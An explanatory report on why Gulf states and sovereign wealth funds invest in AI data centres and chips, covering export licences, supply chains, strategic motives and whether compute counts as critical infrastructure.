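# State and sovereign wealth fund investment in AI computing as a geopolitical strategy

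## What are sovereign wealth funds, AI compute and export licences?

State investment in AI computing is the use of public money to build or buy the data centres and chips that run artificial intelligence. The oil exporters of the Gulf have gone furthest, above all the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. They invest through sovereign wealth funds, which are investment funds that a state owns, and through companies that the state or its funds control. AI compute means the chips that train and run AI models, plus the data centres that house, power and connect those chips. American firms design most of the best chips, and a buyer in the Gulf may need a US export licence before any arrive, however much it can pay. Investment in AI compute has therefore become a matter of foreign policy too.

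### Sovereign wealth funds

Sovereign wealth funds wrote the usual definition of the term in 2008, in a code of conduct called the Santiago Principles. Their association, the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds (IFSWF), explains in *What is a Sovereign Wealth Fund?* that such a fund belongs to a central or regional government, holds at least some foreign financial assets and invests for financial objectives. The definition excludes central bank reserves and public pension funds, whose money ultimately belongs to the policyholders. Many of the funds get their money from oil and gas income, and others from trade surpluses. For AI compute, the most important difference among them is where they invest.

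Norway puts its oil and gas revenue into the Government Pension Fund Global, which does not pay pensions directly despite its name. The fund invests only outside Norway to keep the domestic economy from overheating, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Press conference 12 August* (2026). Spending such sums within a country of under six million people would mostly drive up wages and prices. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Record high krone return in the first half of the year* (2026) gives the fund's value on 30 June 2026 as 22,683 billion kroner, more than two trillion dollars. The money is mainly in small stakes in about 7,100 companies.

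Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF), by contrast, aims to develop the home economy. PIF (2026) reported more than $900 billion in assets, up from $150 billion in 2015, and more than $199 billion of investment inside the kingdom between 2021 and 2025. By its own count, it contributed 11 per cent of non-oil GDP in 2025. The IFSWF calls such funds strategic funds, and traces their spread to the years after the global financial crisis, when low interest rates and slow growth made the older kinds less appealing. They do not quite fit the 2008 definition, since a fund trying to start an industry may accept a lower or later return than a pure investor would. PIF says long-term local investments were among the factors that held down its 2025 return. A data centre at home is this kind of investment, and in 2025 PIF set up a company, Humain, to build them and to develop AI models in Arabic.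 The state oil company, Saudi Aramco, now owns 49 per cent of Humain.

A state holding company, by contrast, owns and oversees operating businesses, often the national airline, telephone company or electricity supplier. Singapore's finance ministry owns one called Temasek. Temasek (2026) valued its portfolio at S$518 billion (US$401 billion) at the end of March 2026, with 43 per cent in portfolio companies with Singapore roots, which employ more than 400,000 people. The rest is in direct investments around the world and in outside funds and partnerships, so the distinction between a holding company and a fund is not sharp in practice. Abu Dhabi, the UAE's largest and most oil-rich emirate, now has a similar holding company, L'IMAD. Zawya's *Abu Dhabi consolidates ADQ assets under new sovereign investor L’IMAD* reports that the new group has more than 250 subsidiaries, including Etihad Airways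 and TAQA, a power and water company. A state that already owns its utility has a head start with data centres because they depend on a supply of electricity.

### From the grid connection to the chip

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers, with a very large power supply. Electricity usually arrives over a high-voltage transmission line. Transformers and switchgear bring it down to a voltage the site can use, and in some cases, as the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, points out, the utility has to build a new substation first. Grid connections are slow to get, so some developers start on their own gas turbines. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is an example: Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a plan to begin with gas generation on site and to add a grid connection as the site grows. (Epoch AI is a research group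 that tracks the growth of AI.)

Data centres back up their main power supply with batteries, which bridge the first moments of an outage, and generators, usually diesel, which take over if it lasts. The International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *Energy demand from AI* notes that operators rarely use either but cannot reach the reliability they need without them. Thousands of chips working on one AI model tend to start and pause together, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports repeated swings in power demand of more than half a site's rated server load within a second. Sites must absorb these swings, and they increasingly use storage, including batteries, to do so.

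From there the power goes to the racks, which are metal cabinets a little over two metres tall. In an ordinary data centre, a rack commonly uses about 10 kilowatts. Nvidia's NVL72, a standard rack for AI, holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs) and uses more than 100 kilowatts. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, but their ability to do many simple calculations at once also suits AI models. The chips are packed close together because they constantly exchange data, and short connections are faster. The IEA calculates that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and expects another fourfold rise by 2027.

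Nearly all of this electricity becomes heat, more than moving air can carry away. A liquid coolant therefore runs through metal plates mounted on the chips and transfers the heat to water. Chillers then remove the heat from the water and release it outdoors. Some do this by evaporating water in a cooling tower. Others blow outside air over coils of refrigerant, which saves most of that water. This matters in the Gulf, where much of the fresh water comes from desalination plants. According to the IEA, cooling uses about 7 per cent of a data centre's electricity at efficient large sites and over 30 per cent at inefficient ones.

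### Training, inference and megawatts

To train a model, chips process an enormous amount of text, images or other data and gradually adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model released in 2025 by Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 500 trillion trillion arithmetic operations. A 2024 iPad Pro would need roughly 400,000 years to do the same job, assuming its memory could hold the model. The amount of computing used to train the leading models has been growing about fivefold a year.

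Inference runs the finished model for its users. One short answer takes very little computing, but a popular model produces answers all day for a great many people. Some newer uses, such as generating video, reasoning at length or carrying out a task as an agent, can consume hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text, according to the IEA. Many AI chips can do both training and inference, and the difference lies more in how the operator arranges them. A big training run is simplest when its chips are in one place and connected by very fast links, whereas an operator can spread inference over many sites.

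For most AI inference, distance from users is a weak reason to put a data centre in one country rather than another, while the supply of power is a strong one. *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the US Department of Commerce's announcement of a very large campus in Abu Dhabi, emphasises that nearly half of humanity lives within 3,200 kilometres. Epoch AI's arithmetic suggests that this proximity matters less than it sounds. A signal in a cable covers 2,500 kilometres in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a model takes about ten seconds to write a thousand words. At the same speed, 3,200 kilometres adds 16 milliseconds, which nobody reading a chatbot's answer would notice. Self-driving cars and AI-driven video games may be exceptions.

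This is also why people in the industry give the size of a data centre in megawatts or gigawatts (1,000 megawatts), and seldom in floor area. Counting chips would not work well either, because chips differ a great deal and owners replace them, while the limit set by the grid connection and cooling plant lasts much longer. Large amounts of power are also hard to find. Epoch AI expected American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 per cent of average electricity generation in the United States, but some 90 per cent of Britain's.

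One gigawatt is roughly the average electricity consumption of the city of Seattle. At 100 kilowatts a rack, it would power 10,000 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, or 720,000 GPUs. The real number is lower, because each rack draws somewhat more than 100 kilowatts and cooling also uses power.

Figures in gigawatts can be hard to compare. One source may count only the computing equipment, while another counts the whole facility, including cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's estimates account for this difference. A megawatt of new chips also does much more computing than a megawatt of old ones. Governments often quote planned capacity. The Abu Dhabi campus, for example, is a 5-gigawatt project, but its first phase is 1 gigawatt. If its owners complete it and run it at full power all year, it will use about 44 terawatt-hours, equal to 9 per cent of the 485 terawatt-hours that the IEA attributes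 to all the world's data centres in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* finds that the largest single site has doubled in power every ten months since mid-2024, so size records are soon broken.

### Who makes the chips, and who can withhold them

A government can pour concrete and string power lines with its own contractors, but "only a handful of firms and countries" can manufacture the most advanced chips, according to *AI, the Gulf, and the US* (Soliman, 2026), a primer from the Middle East Institute in Washington. Soliman contrasts compute with electricity, which every modern state needs but which gives none of them much advantage.

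American companies design most AI chips. Nvidia is the dominant seller and AMD is its best-known rival; both are based in California. Google and Amazon also design chips for their own data centres. Nvidia and AMD own no chip factories, so they send their designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all the leading AI chips, most of them in Taiwan. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuit patterns.

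An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Three companies make almost all of it: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The IEA reports a shortage and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027, so even a buyer with money and permission may have to wait. The last link in the supply chain is the cloud business, which rents out computing over a network. Its largest operators are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. China has its own supply chain, in which Huawei is the best-known designer and SMIC is the main manufacturer, but it lacks ASML's most advanced machines.

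Shares in these companies are easy to buy. Norway's fund has a 612 billion kroner stake in Nvidia, its largest holding, and owns shares in ASML, all three memory makers and all three cloud companies. On average, it holds 1.5 percent of a listed company. A stake of that size brings dividends and a vote at the annual meeting, but no claim on the company's chip supply.

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a given buyer abroad. The United States can require one for a chip made in Taiwan because its rules also cover foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, software or equipment, as the leading AI chips do. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its powers extend to reexports from one foreign country to another and to transfers between users inside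 a country, as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out.

### Main events, 2017 to 2026

- October 2017: The UAE launched one of the first national AI strategies and, in the same year, appointed the world's first minister for AI.
- 11 March 2024: Abu Dhabi announced MGX, a state-owned company for investing in AI and other technology, with the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the Emirati AI group G42 as founding partners, according to the UAE Embassy's *Artificial Intelligence*.
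- 12 May 2025: Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, launched Humain, as Arab News' *Saudi crown prince launches HUMAIN to position Kingdom as global AI hub* (2025) reported.
- 15 May 2025: The American and Emirati presidents unveiled the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 is to build and American companies are to help operate.
- 28 February 2026: The United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and in the course of the war Gulf data centres came under attack.
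- 10 July 2026: A BIS rule allowed the UAE's government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight named American companies to receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a licence.

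## Why do states want AI compute of their own?

Gulf officials give at least six reasons for building AI compute, and most large projects serve several of them. The reasons are easier to tell apart by what each would lead a state to do. A state that wanted only the highest return would invest wherever it could get it, quite possibly in Texas. A state afraid of losing access to AI would build at home, buy from several suppliers and keep some capacity spare. A state that wanted a stronger American alliance would invite American companies to run the data centres.

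### Income after oil

Saudi Arabia wants new sources of income because its exports and budget depend heavily on oil. Oil and oil products make up 69 per cent of its exports, according to the International Monetary Fund's annual review, IMF (2026). The government ran a deficit of 5.8 per cent of GDP in 2025, well above the 4.3 per cent that the IMF had forecast in the middle of that year, as Callen recorded. Excluding oil income and interest payments, the IMF puts the 2025 deficit at 23.3 per cent of non-oil GDP.

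The war with Iran in 2026 raised the price of oil but made oil much harder to ship, though Saudi Arabia could pipe some of its crude to the Red Sea. By October, higher prices had largely made up for the lost volume and lifted Saudi revenue above prewar estimates, but spending was set to rise faster (Martin, *Saudi Arabia sees deeper budget deficits ahead*, 2026). In November the finance minister, Mohammed Aljadaan, put the year's deficit at 245 billion riyals ($65 billion), or 4.9 per cent of GDP (Xinhua, *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit*, 2026).

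Aljadaan also announced that non-oil activity had reached a record 57.7 per cent of GDP. The war contributed substantially to that record. According to *沙特2027年预算出炉*, a Chinese report on the budget statement (刘, 2026), oil activity fell by 14.6 per cent up to the third quarter, while non-oil activity grew by only 1.8 per cent. The government expects taxes to supply a third of its revenue in 2026.

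Saudi Arabia aims for AI to contribute 12 per cent of GDP by the end of the decade, and the UAE aims for 40 per cent by 2031, according to *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026). The Emirati target is so high that it can hardly refer to an AI industry alone, and it presumably counts much of the output of every business that uses AI. An official Emirati paper (UAE Embassy, 2024) describes the economic change more loosely, as a move from oil and gas to data and "compute".

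Building data centres at home makes sense for a government that wants a domestic industry as well as income. If it wanted only income, it could buy shares in the American companies that earn most from AI, as Norway's fund does, without needing an export licence.

### Exporting computing instead of fuel

*UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (Abigael, 2026) reports that Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, spoke at a festival in Dubai in October 2026 about the UAE's chance to export intelligence rather than energy. A country with natural gas can ship it to foreign power stations, or burn it at home to power AI chips and sell their output abroad over data cables. The service is usually sold by the token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes.

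The six Gulf monarchies hold 21.4 per cent of the world's natural gas reserves, 32.6 per cent of its crude oil reserves and four of the ten largest sovereign wealth funds, according to a Middle East Institute report on a shared Gulf "AI stack". The institute thinks that with these advantages they could become the third major centre of AI compute, after the United States and China, and install 5 to 10 per cent of the world's new AI GPUs over the next decade. They would sell computing to countries in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia that cannot build enough of their own. All of this assumes that Washington keeps approving chip exports to the Gulf.

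If a state is building AI compute for export, we would expect it to build far more than its own people can use and to have foreign customers. The UAE's 5-gigawatt campus is far more than its roughly 11 million residents can use, but there is little evidence of foreign customers. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) notes that G42's announcement of the project names no overseas customers and forecasts no export revenue, and that the government has no official target for replacing energy exports with AI.

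Officials prefer to talk about the volume of tokens produced. The UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, has spoken of 60 trillion tokens, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Targets 60 Trillion AI Tokens To Become 'Factory of Intelligence'*. Essaid (2026) reported in *Abu Dhabi’s G42 to build ‘agent factory’ to manage self-running AI systems* that G42 plans a centre that could produce up to 100 trillion a day. A G42 executive quoted in Dayanand's *The next global crisis* expects quadrillions a day from a single gigawatt. Tokens are much cheaper to produce with a small model than with a large one, so without a price these totals are a poor guide to income.

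Xiao's case also depends on geography. *UAE a global leader in artificial intelligence, says G42 CEO* (Reddy, 2026) reports that he told an interviewer G42 can serve nearly four billion people, from Singapore to Milan, with low latency from Abu Dhabi. But distance adds little delay to an AI model's answer, so a customer in Milan can buy from Virginia or Norway almost as easily, and Abu Dhabi has to compete on price or available capacity. Xiao acknowledged that in Africa, one of the markets he has in mind, the challenge is "commercialisation and near-term returns".

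The first large customers may be American. G42 is building Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the campus, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. If those companies sell the tokens, G42 will earn something closer to rent than to the revenue an oil exporter earns.

### Secure access and the American alliance

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told a summit in Dubai in February 2024 that every country needs to "own the production of their own intelligence". Al Olama replied, "We completely subscribe to that vision," and said this was why the UAE was building language models and mobilising compute. *How Gulf Region Sovereign Wealth Funds Are Building Jensen Huang's AI Layer* (Ma) reports the exchange. Huang had a commercial interest in the argument because Nvidia sells chips, but the worry he appealed to is reasonable, since a country that rents all its AI from abroad can lose it through a decision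 it has no part in.

G42 has partly diversified its suppliers. Xiao said in January that it had licences for chips from Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras, a smaller Californian designer that G42 backed as a startup. That helps if one company runs short, but not if the US government objects, because all three are American. A data centre that OpenAI and Oracle operate also gives the Emirati state no spare capacity unless the contracts reserve some for it.

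Saudi Arabia has kept more ties to Chinese technology companies. *AI Ambitions of the Gulf States*, a paper from the Riyadh research institute Rasanah, lists a $400 million Huawei cloud region in the city and work with the Chinese model developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. The United States is still by far the kingdom's main technology partner.

A state that wants American protection has the opposite incentive, since it may have to give up Chinese suppliers in return. G42 made that choice in December 2023. *‘We cannot work with both sides’* (Confino, 2023) describes the company's turn towards the United States after American officials had raised concerns about its Chinese ties. Rasanah cites reports that G42 then sold all its investments in China, including a $100 million stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Reddy reported that by January 2026 Xiao was calling American technology companies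 the UAE's principal partners in AI.

Hosting American companies may also give Washington another reason to defend the host. Bilal Saab of TRENDS US, a research group, told a conference that AI had become the driver of the relationship, but that "the anchor remains security and defense". He asked his audience to imagine an attack on a data centre like the one on Saudi oil facilities in 2019. G42's executive also compared the company's safeguards for chips with the strict terms on which the UAE obtained American nuclear cooperation, according to Dayanand's account of the conference. On this view, accepting American controls is part of the bargain, whereas a state mainly worried about access would resent them.

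### Bargaining weight, status and language

Soliman argues that a Gulf state able to offer both cheap oil and large-scale computing would matter more to its partners. A government with that aim would try to become hard to replace and use its money to extract concessions along the way. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over a decade. According to EnterpriseAM's *The UAE's USD 1.4 tn US investment might ease access to AI*, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, was reportedly seeking easier access to chips when he met President Trump before the pledge was announced.

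Status is harder to separate from the other motives. AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalisms Chapter 7* (2024) connects the UAE's hope of becoming a world leader in AI with a national plan to be the "best country in the world" by 2071. A government seeking prestige would favour record sizes and early announcements, and Xiao calls the Abu Dhabi campus the largest outside the United States. But a developer building a data centre purely for profit would probably advertise its size too, so publicity about size is weak evidence that a state is seeking status.

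A Gulf state that wants control over its data and language would train models in Arabic and keep government records on machines in the country. Huang told the Dubai summit that AI "codifies your culture", and Gulf states have acted on this idea. The UAE has its Falcon Arabic models, Saudi Arabia has ALLaM, and Qatar is collecting Arabic-language data through a project called Al-Fanar. None of this requires several gigawatts, so the motive can explain a national model and a government cloud, but not the size of the Abu Dhabi campus.

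Storing data within a country can also keep it accessible to that country's government, so residents may not consider this better than storing it on an American server. AI Now Institute's *Beyond Techwashing* treats the UAE's AI policy as a security regime and cites Human Rights Watch on mass surveillance there.

### How the four states compare

| State | Building at home | Investing abroad | Foreign technology partners | Motives that fit best |
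|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5-gigawatt campus; OpenAI and Oracle to operate the first gigawatt | Stakes in xAI and Anthropic; American data centres | American, after G42's break with China | Export of compute, American alliance |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain, with plans for 600,000 Nvidia GPUs | $3 billion in xAI, since converted into SpaceX shares | Mainly American, some Chinese | Domestic industry, secure access |
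| Qatar | Qai, a state AI company that invests at home and abroad | Stakes in xAI and Databricks | Mainly American | Returns, control of data and language |
| Kuwait | A cloud region with Microsoft | Share in an AI infrastructure partnership with BlackRock and Microsoft | American | Returns |

Kuwait fits poorly with any explanation based on oil alone. The IMF's October forecast had its GDP falling 16.7 per cent in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Forecasts Double-Digit 2026 GDP Contractions in Four Oil Exporters* (2026). Arab News' *IMF raises Qatar’s 2026 GDP forecast, sees 14.5% contraction* (2026) gives the revised forecast for Qatar. Gulam's *Oman economy to grow 4.1% as Gulf faces contraction* (2026) puts the equivalent falls at 3.9 per cent for the UAE and 3.3 per cent for Saudi Arabia. One year of war is a poor measure of long-term dependence on oil. Still, of these four countries,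 the interruption of exports hurt the UAE and Saudi Arabia least, and they have the biggest building plans. Kuwait, which it hurt most, has mainly invested in other people's projects.

The UAE's choices look more like those of an ally than of a state guarding against every supplier. It has concentrated its dependence on one country and tried to make that country value the arrangement. Saudi Arabia is harder to classify. Its Chinese partnerships fit a wish for secure access but may just be ordinary commerce, and its $3 billion stake in an American AI company does not bring chips to Saudi Arabia.

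### Is this only diversification money in a fashionable sector?

A sceptic would say that Gulf governments are investing in AI because they need to spend on something other than oil and everyone else is buying AI, and that the strategic reasons came later. An IMF paper of December 2025 urged them to diversify faster whatever the price of oil. They have also followed investment fashions before. Hancock recalls that PIF and Mubadala put large sums into SoftBank's $93 billion Vision Fund, which became notorious for its losses on WeWork. MEED's *AI will disrupt every sector says G42 head* (2024) reports that Xiao said in January 2024 that he did not "really care" whether each company in G42's portfolio had a plan for great cash returns, but that those without an AI plan did not belong there. His remark is about as consistent with a craze as with a long-term strategy.

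The UAE's early start in AI, the usual explanation for why it wants its own compute, is only part of the answer. It had an AI strategy and an AI minister in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. But as The National (2023) describes it, the goal of that strategy was to use AI, not to own gigawatts of chips. The UAE wanted to make government more efficient and to change eight sectors, including space, water and education.

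The concessions the UAE has made are better evidence of a strategic motive. G42 gave up its Chinese investments and submitted to American controls so that it could build in Abu Dhabi, whereas an investor following fashion could have just bought American shares. The recent profits do little to support the strategic case. When Hancock wrote in June, Gulf investors in SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, were expecting windfalls of several billion dollars from its stock market listing. A Gulf fund could have made those gains by holding shares in an American company, without building anything at home.

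Tighter budgets may show which of the two readings is right more clearly than any strategy document. The UAE's foreign ministry, quoted by Ma, says that regional tensions have brought "no change to investment plans". In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman says PIF will keep developing strategic sectors, though the IMF wants it to invest more selectively. MEED's *Saudi budget trims spending as debt costs climb* (2026) reports that the kingdom's financing costs will rise 31 per cent in 2027, and that cuts to utility subsidies will offset the increase. If those cuts reach data centres, Saudi Arabia will be giving up some of the cheap power meant to attract customers.

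## What does it mean to treat compute as critical infrastructure?

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm a country, and which the state therefore protects by law. Electricity and water are the usual examples. A government that adds AI compute to the list has a reason to pay for it even if it earns nothing. The argument for doing so has five parts:

1. Hospitals, banks, tax offices and other essential services come to depend on AI.
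2. Foreign companies, which answer to foreign governments, supply most of it.
3. New capacity takes years to build, so a country cannot replace a lost supply during a crisis.
4. Private buyers pay for their own reliability and not for the country's.
5. The state should therefore secure a minimum supply.

There is something in each of these, but together they support a far smaller investment than the campuses now going up in the Gulf.

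### Does the argument hold?

Ordinary computing is already essential. In July 2022, two data centres serving an NHS trust failed in a heatwave and took down most clinical IT systems at three hospitals, according to the UK government policy paper *Data centres*. But those machines held patient records and ran hospital software, and the evidence that essential services depend on AI is weaker. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) bases its case mainly on cyber security, arguing that attackers now use AI models to break into networks and defenders need similar models to keep up. It calls the danger prospective, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems. An organisation is also less dependent on AI if it keeps a fallback. A hospital that uses AI to draft letters, for example, can go back to typing them if it still has the staff.

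The evidence for foreign concentration is much stronger. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced models. In Europe, three non-EU companies hold over 70 per cent of the cloud market, according to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). European providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered.

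The American government has also shown that it can cut off access to AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses that had built them into their work had to stop mid-task. Foreign users got the more widely used model back on 1 July.

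These customers had lost a model, not the chips to run it on, so a national data centre would not have helped them by itself. They would also have needed another model, most obviously an open-weight one, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

The claim about building time is true of large sites. Cruzes (2026) points out in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* that chips are quick to install, but grids, substations and permits take much longer. Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026) report in *Data centres*, a briefing for British MPs, that permission to connect to the grid can take years. Britain has about 2 gigawatts of data centres and, on the government's estimate, will need around 6 by 2030. But a country with 2 gigawatts could probably free up a few megawatts in an emergency, if the government had the legal power and suitable chips were already in the buildings.

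Private buyers pay for some resilience, including backup power and second suppliers, but an operator bears only part of the cost when its data centre fails. The UK government estimates that outages cost customers £0.7 billion in lost productivity in 2019. Companies also tend to prepare for the failures they expect, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that existing continuity plans had not allowed for a government ordering a supplier to withdraw its product. A state can correct much of this through regulation, without buying chips itself. For example, it can require operators to keep backups, as it requires banks to hold capital.

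A state can secure a minimum of computing capacity without owning it, by negotiating guarantees of access, reserving capacity by contract or sharing a facility with its neighbours. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe built Galileo even though the two were allies. The comparison is a good argument for having a fallback, but a poor guide to the cost of matching the leaders, because a satellite system can do its job for many years, whereas the cost of training a leading AI model has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016.

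### Electricity, oil and telecoms

| | AI compute | Electricity | Oil | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How essential is it? | Increasingly; many users can still fall back on people or simpler software | Most activity stops within hours | Transport stops within weeks | Emergency calls and most payments depend on it |
| Are there substitutes? | Often: smaller models, older chips or waiting | Few beyond backup generators | Some, but switching takes years | Some: other networks and satellites |
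| Can a country store it? | No, though it can keep chips and copies of models | Only a little, in batteries and reservoirs | Yes, for years | No |
| How fast does it lose value? | Within a few years | Power stations last for decades | Stored crude stays useful | Cables last for decades, electronics for less |
| Can people use it from afar? | Yes, over a data cable | Only across a connected grid | No, someone has to ship it | No, a local network must reach the user |

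Compute cannot be stockpiled like oil. Oil-importing members of the International Energy Agency must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, but no country can save a chip's idle hours for later use. A government could keep spare chips in a warehouse, but they would age there. Gains in model efficiency partly make up for this, because they let old chips run better models over time. By the estimate Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the computing needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months.

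A stored copy of a model is the closest AI equivalent to an oil reserve. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes and fit on one ordinary hard drive. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep such copies, along with the machines to run them, rather than count on being able to download a model later. The US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in July 2026.

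Because compute can be used remotely, it is easier to import than oil but also easier to cut off. A country under an oil embargo still has its stored oil and the tankers already at sea, while a company can shut off access to a model in minutes.

How much computing can move abroad depends on the type of work. Cruzes rates training as hard to move because its chips must work in step. He rates batch work, such as analysing records overnight, as easy to move, and places inference in between because it should stay near its users. His view of inference seems too cautious for chatbots and other text tools, because a long cable adds little delay.

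Electricity may be the better model for sharing compute. Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI* that states usually controlled the early grids, which later grew into regional and international networks. Countries on a shared grid can supply power to a neighbour whose own supply fails. Friendly countries could pool emergency compute in the same way, though each would have to trust the others not to keep it for themselves in a crisis.

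### Protecting, providing and controlling

Governments use the label "critical infrastructure" for three different policies, any of which a state can adopt without the others. They may give data centres legal protection and duties, pay for computing capacity, or decide who can own or use it.

Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, alongside water, energy and the emergency services. But in March 2026 the government acknowledged that there were still no minimum requirements for data centres' cyber security or resilience.

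The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would make data centres an essential service. It would cover sites with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if the owner uses the site only for its own IT. Operators would have to manage risks and report serious incidents, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, could inspect and fine them. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) gives the deadlines as 24 hours for a first report and 72 hours for a fuller one. The Bill is not yet law and returns to the House of Lords on 7 December 2026.

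Singapore's parliament passed a Digital Infrastructure Bill in October 2026, under which about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need licences. The regulator can fine firms up to S$1 million or 10 per cent of their turnover in Singapore (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*). The EU's NIS2 cyber security directive already applies to data centres.

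In the Gulf, the case for special protection rests more on defence than on published duties for operators. Ma wrote after Iran's drone strikes in March that data centres there receive the same security priority as critical energy assets. The claim comes from an opinion column, and air defence does not legally require operators to keep a hospital's systems running.

Saudi Arabia's creation of Humain in 2025 is a clear case of public provision. The company plans more than $100 billion of investment and 2,200 megawatts of data centres, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The EU wants to triple its data centre capacity in five to seven years, partly with public money. Such capacity does little for resilience if commercial customers use all of it and the state has no right to take some back in an emergency.

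The rules for public buyers in the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act are mainly about control. Each member state would have to identify the public services that matter to public order, and judge the harm if a foreign state read their data or a supplier cut them off. It would then choose one of three "assurance levels", numbered 2 to 4, for the cloud computing those services buy. Level 1 would be the minimum for other public bodies. Providers could certify themselves at level 1, but would need an independent audit for the higher levels. A public body using an unsuitable cloud service would have up to 12 months to move, with exceptions where no suitable service exists or the cost is disproportionate.

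The act was still a proposal in mid-November, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). CCIA, a technology industry association, objects to it in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026). Irion and Warso's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) criticises it on different grounds, arguing that it is more likely to preserve the status quo than to reduce dependence. Their prediction seems more plausible for most purchases, because Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* quotes an assurance that public services will mainly need levels 1 and 2, with the stricter levels for "extremely critical areas".

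In August, *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the British government was also considering a power to ban essential services from buying from risky vendors. In the UAE, the most important rule on who may have the chips is the American BIS rule of July 2026, which names the bodies that can receive them without a licence.

### How much would a health service need?

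Suppose that a country loses access to foreign AI services but still has electricity, working chips and a copy of a large open-weight model. How much inference capacity would its health service need? No standard figure exists for the load per employee, so this estimate rests on assumptions:

- The service has one million staff, and half of them use AI on a given day.
- Each user makes 40 requests a day and receives answers averaging 500 tokens.
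- Demand at the busiest time is four times the average.
- One GPU produces 500 tokens a second across all its users, after allowing for the time it spends reading their requests.
- The service keeps half as many GPUs again in reserve.

The staff would need 10 billion tokens a day, or about 116,000 a second on average and 463,000 at the peak. Meeting that demand would take about 930 GPUs, or 1,390 with the reserve. Twenty of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, which hold 1,440 GPUs in total, would be enough.

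For comparison, Woodward and Rogoyski describe a cluster of 100,000 GPUs as the working unit for frontier AI in 2026. It costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts. At the same cost and power per GPU, the health service's 20 racks would cost $43 million to $72 million and use 2 to 3 megawatts. The 100,000-GPU training cluster would be about 70 times as large. It would also need researchers who know how to train a leading model, and its owner would have to keep expanding it to match competitors.

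The weakest assumption is that staff ask only for short answers, since an AI agent can use a thousand times as much computing per request. If one request in a hundred went to such an agent, the total load would rise about elevenfold, requiring some 16,000 GPUs, 21 to 28 megawatts of power and $500 million to $800 million. In a real cut-off, the service would probably ration agents and reserve capacity for urgent work.

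A tax authority could manage with less capacity because much of its work can wait. If it processed the same number of tokens evenly over day and night, it would have no peak to plan for, and five racks would be enough.

The fallback would be worse than the service it replaced. Woodward and Rogoyski call such a capability "a floor, not parity". British and American government testers tried Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws. It never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so in about 20 of the tasks. A hospital could still use Kimi K3 to summarise notes, but a cyber security team would miss the better model.

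Even a dozen services of this size, all with the heavier load, would need less than 350 megawatts, about 7 per cent of the planned Abu Dhabi campus, and the UAE has no health service with a million staff. Resilience at home can therefore justify a small part of the campus, but the rest has to be justified by exports or by what it adds to the American alliance.

### Does the label just excuse subsidy and secrecy?

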